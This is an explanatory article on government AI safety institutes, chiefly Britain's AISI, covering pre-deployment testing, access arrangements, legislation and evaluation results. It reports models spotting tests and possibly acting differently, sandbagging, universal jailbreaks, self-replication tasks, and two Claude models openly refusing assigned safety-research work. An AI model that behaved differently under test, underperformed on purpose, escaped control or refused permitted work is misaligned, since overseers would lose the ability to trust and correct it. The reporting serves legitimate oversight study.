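# Government AI safety institutes and state-led testing of frontier models

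## What government testing of frontier models is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can write prose, program, answer chemistry questions and operate other software, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Because the frontier keeps moving, a working definition needs a cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test frontier models, often before the developer releases them (pre-deployment testing). These bodies are usually called AI safety institutes, though some now have other names.

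Britain launched the first government AI safety institute, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023, the month of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI wrote that there was "no playbook" for such an institute. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before release. It was renamed the AI Security Institute, still abbreviated AISI, in February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. The American one, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department.

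### Why governments want their own tests

A developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that outsiders often lack information about the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of the company's own tests. More openness would only partly solve this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Companies also have weak incentives to test thoroughly, since one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from misuse would fall on people who never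 bought the product.

The argument so far supports independent testing, which private groups such as METR and Apollo Research can also do. Brundage and colleagues would rely mainly on private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the skill and speed. The case for a state tester rests on access to secret information. To judge whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon, a tester has to know who is trying to make one and which steps usually stop them. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes its methods and predates its change of name, notes that such work often needs highly sensitive information about ways of causing harm and about hostile actors. Officials also want early warning, so that if a new model will make cyberattacks cheaper, the agencies that defend networks learn of it before attackers do.

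A government test does not certify that a model is safe, and AISI said in the same account that the science was too young for anyone to do that.

### The stages of a test

Before a test, the institute and the developer have to agree on which model and version the testers will get, and for how long. AISI initially picked models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, judging roughly by the computing power used in training, and it conceded that this could miss dangerous systems. Because the company is handing over an unreleased product, AISI gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name. The institute also wants guarantees that the developer will not log the test questions. Timing the tests is becoming harder. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge during development, which a test just before release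 would catch late.

AISI initially chose to test whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they affect people, for example through manipulation, whether they could act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, and how strong their safeguards are. For each risk, staff try to map how an ability could lead to actual harm. They hope to use that map to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that indicates severe risk and should trigger some action. Ideally, they would write down before the test which result would cross the threshold. AISI described this as a goal it was still working towards.

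Testers use stand-in tasks because it would be unsafe to check for weapons skills by having a model help build a weapon. These tasks include sets of questions, "capture the flag" exercises in which the model must find hidden text on a target computer, and simulated networks called cyber ranges. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw something harmful out of the model. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes one such study, in which non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet alone. Human studies are slow and expensive, so AISI planned to start with automated tests that take a few days and to move on to experts and volunteers, over several weeks, only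 where the first results looked worrying.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, and test results depend a good deal on it. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, or build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, AISI found that the best scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024 without any improvement to the underlying model. If testers tune the set-up on the same tasks they use for scoring, the model looks more capable than it is, so AISI uses separate tasks for each.

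Testers then score the results. A model either finds a flag or doesn't. For open questions, a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by specialists, and human markers check that its grades agree with theirs. Raw scores mean little without a baseline. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, so a model that gets half of either set right has outscored them. Because the launch date may be close, AISI tries to settle the method and draft the report before it receives the model.

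The developer should receive the results before release. The public may see a full report, a summary or nothing. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what a report should record: the model version, the environment, the task, the elicitation, the success criterion, and the assumptions linking the result to a real risk. A score published without these details is very hard to interpret.

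The developer mostly decides what to do after testing. It can strengthen its safeguards, restrict who may use the model, postpone the launch or change nothing. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes strengthening safeguards as the normal use of AISI's findings. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

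### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model began on a machine with a network connection but no login for the target, and had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a customer could get the finished product to do.

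A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do unasked, such as acting outside its instructions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, with chances to secretly sabotage safety research. They found no case of sabotage, though two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently and openly refused the work.

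Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop misuse, and a safeguard test is an attempt to get round them. Testers mainly look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. AISI has found one in every system it has tested. Finding one is taking more effort, at least for some models and some kinds of request. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's experts needed had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models, and AISI measured a fortyfold difference in effort between two models released six months apart.

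A model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards are separate things, though headlines can easily conflate them. A very capable model that behaves well is still dangerous in a criminal's hands if its safeguards are weak, and a model with excellent safeguards is a danger to its own developer if it behaves badly.

### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options for access in detail. A tester with only the public interface has the same access as any customer. Filters may block the answers, and usage limits may prevent the tester from repeating tests often enough for sound statistics. The tester can report what the product let through during testing, but only after the release.

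By testing an early version of a model, testers can find a danger while the developer can still address it. But the finding strictly applies only to that version, and the developer may keep changing the model until launch.

With the safeguards off, a tester can tell whether a model is unable to do something harmful or merely refuses to do it. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or may disable the filters around its ordinary model. Either gives a better idea of how much harm the model could do if somebody broke its protections. AISI wanted to test the helpful-only model and the release version side by side because both the underlying risk and the adequacy of the safeguards were in question. Developers sometimes agree to such access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* mentions a panel of outside specialists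 who worked with a helpful-only model.

Some testers want access to a model's internals so they can retrain it or read the numerical states it computes while producing an answer. This can reveal abilities and habits that never appear in conversation. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted the fullest form of such access on a closed commercial model.

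With internal records, such as the company's own test results, a description of the training data and the design of the filters, a tester can check the company's claims, including whether it published only its best runs. Companies sometimes share little of this. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not verify this. Access can also differ between models within a single exercise. In the sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5.

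The time testers get matters about as much as any of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun the ones that broke. Companies have reasons for limiting access. Deep access could leak trade secrets or reveal how to defeat the filters, and supervising outsiders takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site work can address most of these concerns, which seems plausible because other industries routinely use such measures.

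### Why a failed attempt does not prove that an ability is absent

A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that the model did not manage it with the tools, budget and prompts it had. Better scaffolding might have been enough. AISI acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate the ceiling of what models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that even the successes on Zero Energy should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same range are even weaker evidence of what it cannot do.

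Another problem is that models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use and may act differently when they do. Souly and colleagues found that, with written reasoning switched on, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. They accept that a model inclined to sabotage might hold back until it was confident of not being caught, which would produce the same clean result. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that Apollo Research concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence either way. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) concludes from this problem that testers now need to see inside the models.

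A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. By December 2025, AISI had seen models do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously.

Repeated failures under determined elicitation are more informative than one failure in a hurried week, and scoring partial progress shows how close the model came to succeeding. Successes also need careful interpretation. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within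 hours, not days.

### Five questions for every case

Governments have built very different arrangements around this same procedure. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who gets access? A developer may give an early version to its own government, to an allied one, to several or to none, and it may give one of them a fuller version than another.
2. Under what power? Access can rest on a law, a contract or goodwill. AISI depends on goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider its access to unreleased models to have been under threat.
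3. Who sets the threshold? It may be the developer, the testing body or a legislature. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before a release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.
4. What is published? Secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, and it also keeps outsiders from checking the testers' work.
5. What follows from a bad result? The consequence can be anything from a private conversation to a ban on release. AISI said in October 2026 that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

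## Britain's AI Security Institute: a testing body without legal powers

### From taskforce to institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in the summer of 2023. According to summaries on AISI's website, within 11 weeks the Taskforce had recruited professors from Cambridge and Oxford, agreed four research partnerships and formed an advisory board that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By the end of October it had tripled the capacity of its research team, hired leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and helped to establish Britain's fastest supercomputer. The government turned the Taskforce into an institute in November. By May 2024, the technical team had more than 30 researchers.

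The Taskforce shifted its focus to safety and risk after it had started work. At a hearing, a House of Lords committee raised this shift with Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, and asked whether Britain wanted to be a hub for safety or to profit from AI. Camrose replied that this might be a false choice, because people would adopt AI only if it deserved their trust.

The government made AISI a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). This needed no Act of Parliament and kept the testers close to ministers and the security services. It also left AISI without powers of its own, and ministers can change its name or remit by announcement. Its place in Whitehall may now be changing. In October 2026 AISI's home page still placed it in DSIT, but a letter from Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, lists the AI minister under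 the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

AISI says its structure lets it "operate like a startup", and it has given technical people senior jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. By late 2024, Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving its chief scientist. Policy and operations staff came from the prime minister's office and the national security community, which probably helped the new unit get things done in Whitehall.

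Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than private companies. They cite an article on "urgent and specialist recruitment" by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. This suggests that AISI has not relied only on the ordinary hiring route. In May 2024 AISI announced that it would open an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit. Under an agreement with the American institute a month earlier, the two bodies were to exchange experts and test models together. More generally, DSIT brings in outsiders through an Expert Exchange Programme and a team that searches for AI specialists.

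### Staff, money and computing power

AISI has "over a 100 technical staff", according to DSIT's (2026) annual report for the year to March 2026. That figure excludes the policy and operations teams, so the whole institute is presumably larger than the "roughly 100 employees" reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature reprinted by The Indian Express. The government described AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

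AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. DSIT's research budget for the four years from April 2026 includes £240 million for the institute, an average of £60 million a year. The government promised an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By comparison, Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the American testing centre's funding at $10 million a year.

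AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. It doesn't own these machines, and their value is not part of its budget. The access matters because AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) often do better when testers give them more computing time.

### How AISI gets models it cannot demand

AISI's access to models began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns in 2024 about a Politico story that AISI had been unable to get some models for pre-deployment testing. In a statement carried by WiredGov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models,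 and to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

Since then AISI has added written arrangements with individual companies. DSIT reports that the institute has "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". The AI Security Institute's blog lists several kinds of collaboration:

- In September 2025 it described continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models.
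- In December 2025 it signed a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to expand an existing collaboration.
- In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects.

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intent that normally neither side can enforce in court. A memorandum about research need not include early access to every new model. These documents make cooperation more orderly, with named contacts and agreed subjects, but a company could still stop cooperating.

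So far, AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models under this arrangement. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

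Foreign companies have reasons to share valuable secrets with AISI even though it can't demand them. Skilled attackers test their safeguards, apparently at no charge. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that his group had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team shares such results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies said. Companies also get the judgement of people who know about threats that the state keeps secret.

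Outside confirmation also has some value, because a company that claims its model is too dangerous to release can easily be accused of boasting. AISI, which had no product to sell, published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

There is probably a political benefit as well, because ministers have less reason to legislate while voluntary testing works. The threat of a law may be the closest thing AISI has to a legal power. Narayan said in August 2026 that he would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if that came to seem the better mechanism.

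It wouldn't have settled the dispute of September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Narayan confirmed on 12 October that testing had resumed on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

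### Vulnerabilities found and fixed

If AISI's main influence is that companies fix the vulnerabilities it finds, the number of fixes would be a good measure of its worth. The performance section of DSIT's 2025–26 annual report counts the models tested and names the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a key achievement, but gives no total for vulnerabilities found or fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the annual report for their claim that AISI's pre-deployment tests identified "dozens of vulnerabilities". In a written answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan described the total as "a large number".

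An outsider can't tell from either phrase how serious the flaws were or how many the companies fixed. Details of unfixed flaws have to stay secret, but a yearly count of flaws reported, fixed and still unfixed would reveal little, and Parliament could then judge whether the voluntary system works.

In October 2026 ministers said that two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in the government's own computer systems. This figure is easily confused with the less precise one above, but AISI did not find these vulnerabilities by testing models.

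### The change of name

In February 2025 the government changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. On 24 February a minister told the Commons that the new name better reflected what the team had always done (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would work with other parts of government, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It would not focus on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which the department handled through other programmes.

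A narrower remit has advantages. A hundred specialists can't study every harm AI might cause, and few other bodies can test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a weapon. Staying out of disputes about speech also makes the institute less likely to be attacked politically, which matters because it depends on American companies.

The objection is that bias already harms people, and the programmes that inherited the subject may be weaker than AISI. The Tony Blair Institute broadly favours Britain's reliance on existing regulators, but its *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* concludes that many of them lack resources, powers and technical expertise, and that concerns about algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation are going "insufficiently addressed" as a result. On that evidence, the minister's assurance that others were dealing with bias was too optimistic.

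AISI's work changed less than its new name suggests. It has since published research on how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, how a question's wording affects how much they flatter users, and whether AI raises productivity at work. Most of this research is only loosely connected to national security. Bias and discrimination are clearly missing from the published work.

### Inspect

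AISI's most widely shared product is probably Inspect, a software framework for building and running evaluations of language models. AISI published its code for anyone to use in April 2024. Evaluators use Inspect to set the prompts, give the model tools, hold a conversation over several turns, and have a second model mark the answers. Without a framework like this, each team would have to write the code for these tasks itself.

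AISI has kept adding to Inspect. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made tests under the name Inspect Evals. In August 2025 it released a toolkit for sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to stop a model from affecting anything outside. Inspect Scout helps evaluators search transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, for signs that the model cheated or failed for an uninteresting reason. In June 2026 AISI released more of its research software and an engineering playbook.

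Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. DSIT calls it "an international reference point". The department is praising its own work, so adoption abroad is better evidence of Inspect's standing. Common software makes it easier for one institute to rerun another's test, but it doesn't by itself make the results comparable, because two teams can still choose different prompts and computing budgets.

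Inspect also gives Britain some influence that no company or foreign government can take away by withholding a model.

### The frontier AI bill that has not come

In January 2025, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, says in a policy brief that the government had also promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one.

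The tone had changed by July 2025, when the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. She replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing expert regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A medical regulator would deal with AI in medicine, and a financial regulator with AI in banking. This approach makes sense for most software, but it fits frontier models badly because no single regulator covers all their uses and some of the dangers arise before anybody uses the product. In another written answer in April 2026, Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions (republished in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

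The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* also found no movement under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill to meet the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights.

Also in September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the ban would cover systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get round human authorities. The bill would also restrict "precursors", inputs that could help someone build such a system. Its second reading was due on 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law, and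 this one had no government backing.

Narayan's speech of 12 October went a little further. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said. He proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Incident reporting might apply only to the essential services that suffered an attack, and not to the AI companies. Polo was right that the speech left a gap, because nothing in it obliged developers to give AISI their models.

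The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has a much more detailed plan. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*. The report calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. ControlAI would instead make AISI the regulator, with the power to license developers.

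### Would legal powers secure access?

One argument for a law is that voluntary cooperation can easily fail. A company under commercial pressure might give AISI too little time for testing, or stop cooperating after a damaging report. The companies most likely to refuse are those whose models most need outside testing. A statutory duty would apply to all developers, so a cooperative company would not lose time to a rival that skipped testing. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee heard that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

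A British testing law would face a practical difficulty because the main developers are American. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, and a company that wants British customers would have to take them seriously. But the company might launch in Britain later than elsewhere, and AISI would then test the model before its British release but after it was on sale in America. A British law would also have been of limited use in September 2026, because the request to withhold models came from the White House. Developers would have faced both a British duty and an American request, and it's hard to believe that they would have put Britain first.

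The case against a law is that compulsion could damage voluntary testing that already works. At present a company can show AISI an unfinished model, with its safeguards off, without handing evidence to a body that can punish it. If the tester could also block the launch, the company's lawyers would have reason to limit access to whatever the statute required, and they might contest the method and the findings. Formal procedures would also slow a process that now sometimes produces public results within a week. Some in industry fear wider effects. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, warned in October against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

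These costs count more heavily against ControlAI's design than against the committee's. A separate regulator could order access and take the blame for a delay while AISI remained a research body. The separation would not be perfect, since developers would know that AISI's evidence might reach the regulator, but they already cooperate knowing that it reaches ministers and the security services. A narrow law that guaranteed access and testing time, and left any power to stop a release with another body, looks like the best option. It would make access more secure than it is now, though a foreign government could still obstruct it.

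### The proposal to rely less on early access

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew a different lesson from the interruption, arguing that AISI can no longer count on privileged access and should put more effort into work that does not depend on it.

They propose that AISI help build a British market in AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems work as claimed. They accept that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit. With steady government support, Inspect could become the industry's standard tool, which would cut costs for new firms. AISI could also help write the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may want a domestic supplier. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that met those requirements. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030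 with the right interventions, though such a forecast deserves caution.

They also want AISI to lead research on neglected problems, such as verification (for example, checking that a developer is keeping to agreed rules) and how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. Narayan had suggested in October that Britain might use its experience in chip design to develop verification technology.

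Most of this would be worth doing even if early access were guaranteed. But it can't fully replace early testing, because AISI couldn't use a standard or a research programme to warn the National Cyber Security Centre about a model due out next month. Early access probably also helps AISI recruit, since it advertises that access to applicants and can't match private-sector pay.

The paper warns against stretching the technical staff too thinly and says AISI should avoid becoming a research funder. AISI already is one to some extent. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, announced support for 60 projects, with £27 million from AISI and its partners.

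## How a model is tested before release: question sets, joint trials and simulated networks

### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024 AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested two unreleased models together: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes had never shared results from parallel testing of a model. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the published reports describe the testing method step by step.

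US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and gave the developers their findings before launch. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both describe the institutes' time with the model only as "a limited period". The Sonnet tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, and the o1 tests covered all of these except safeguards. The o1 report adds that the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lent specialists to US AISI for the hacking tests, while the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, which is support a private tester would struggle to get.

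Some of the tests were sets of questions and others were agent tasks. In the agent tasks described in the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the testers' software sent the model a task description, a list of its tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in a closed environment, added the output to the record and sent everything back, repeating the cycle until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Experts also watched the models work, and for some hacking tasks that Sonnet had failed, they gave it hints to find out how much human help it needed.

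Before the real test, staff tried the set-up on practice tasks, checked the results by hand and fixed whatever was limiting the model's performance. They had to do this twice with o1. The early version they had received kept making mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers, so they changed the prompts and gave it simple ways to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

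The institutes gave each model ten attempts at every hacking task and usually reported "Pass@10", the share of tasks that it solved at least once. This can be much higher than the average success rate per attempt. On 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, o1 succeeded in 34.5% of attempts but solved 45% of the challenges at least once. Pass@10 makes sense for an attacker who can easily see whether an attempt worked and try again, but it would be misleading for one who gets caught after the first failure.

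### What the joint tests found

CAISI tested biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. It used 1,166 of the 1,967 questions and compared the models with PhD-level experts. The experts could leave questions blank but the models had to answer, so CAISI gave the experts credit for each blank equal to the probability of guessing correctly. Because the experts had access to software for some questions, CAISI gave the models a programming tool with biology packages. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts with the tool, but significantly worse without it. The tool made no clear difference on questions about cloning, where the experts stayed well ahead. AISI did not publish its biology results.

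The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with o1-preview, GPT-4o and the earlier Sonnet. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
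| Improving machine-learning models (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

"Apprentice" here means someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. AISI's reviewers rated each task on a skill scale that went up to the level of a well-resourced state, but most tasks were at the two lowest levels and none was above the level of an individual expert.

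Sonnet's scores changed between the two exercises. They rose from 32.5% to 35% on the public hacking challenges and from 36% to 46% on the apprentice tasks. AISI counted 14 apprentice tasks the first time and 13 the second, so the whole rise on those tasks could come from solving one more and dropping one from the list. In machine learning, Sonnet scored 57% in the first exercise, but no comparison model, apparently including Sonnet, scored above 49% in the second. Changes to the set-up or luck could explain these differences. Either way, a gap of ten points between two models in the table means little. The technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also gives o1 two different scores on the apprentice tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the results.

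The task-by-task comparison is better evidence. On the public challenges, o1 solved everything that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them solved. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the third in only one. This suggests a real gain in a narrow area.

The safeguard tests on Sonnet gave clearer results. CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. AISI also used its own methods and found it could get past them routinely. Both noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that a developer may have further protections around the model.

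The institutes said their results should not be read as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release. They had spent far less on running the models than it would cost to have a person do the same work, and they expected users with more time to get better results. AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. The public learned of the results four weeks after Sonnet's launch and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI mentioned the joint test in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

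### Two years of results in the Frontier AI Trends Report

A year later, AISI compiled its results on more than 30 models in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It normally ran each task ten times per model. The charts don't name the models or their developers, so readers can use the report to follow progress at the frontier but not to choose between companies.

For biology and chemistry, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on matters such as experiment design and laboratory technique. It used the average scores of its doctoral-level experts as baselines. Models first beat the biology baseline of 38% in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the baseline in relative terms, answering roughly 61% of the questions correctly. The baseline is an average over many experts, so it is a poor guide to the knowledge of the one specialist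 a weapons programme would need.

AISI also tested whether models could help in a laboratory by asking them to write complete experimental protocols. Grading models scored these out of ten, with a score below five meaning that an essential component was missing, and AISI checked some in a real laboratory. Models began producing workable protocols in late 2024. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, whose average in biology was 44%. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This last finding is only a correlation, since diligent people might both ask more questions and do better work.

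The best models completed half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with under 9% in late 2023. In 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires ten years of experience. AISI also estimated how long each task would take a human expert. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

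To test autonomy, AISI used software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. Models finished fewer than 5% of them in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. AISI also tested the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. On 11 of these tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%. The tasks were simplified, and models did much better at early steps, such as obtaining computing power, than at later steps. AISI also searched over 2,700 records of past tests for cases of models reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, and found none.

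The safeguard results varied more. AISI broke one model's protections against biological misuse in ten minutes and another's in over seven hours, a fortyfold difference. Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concluded that resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into its defences.

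### Which of those numbers 2026 has overtaken

The human baselines should remain useful as models change, because they measure people. The model scores cover only systems released by October 2025, so they are best read as minimums for current models.

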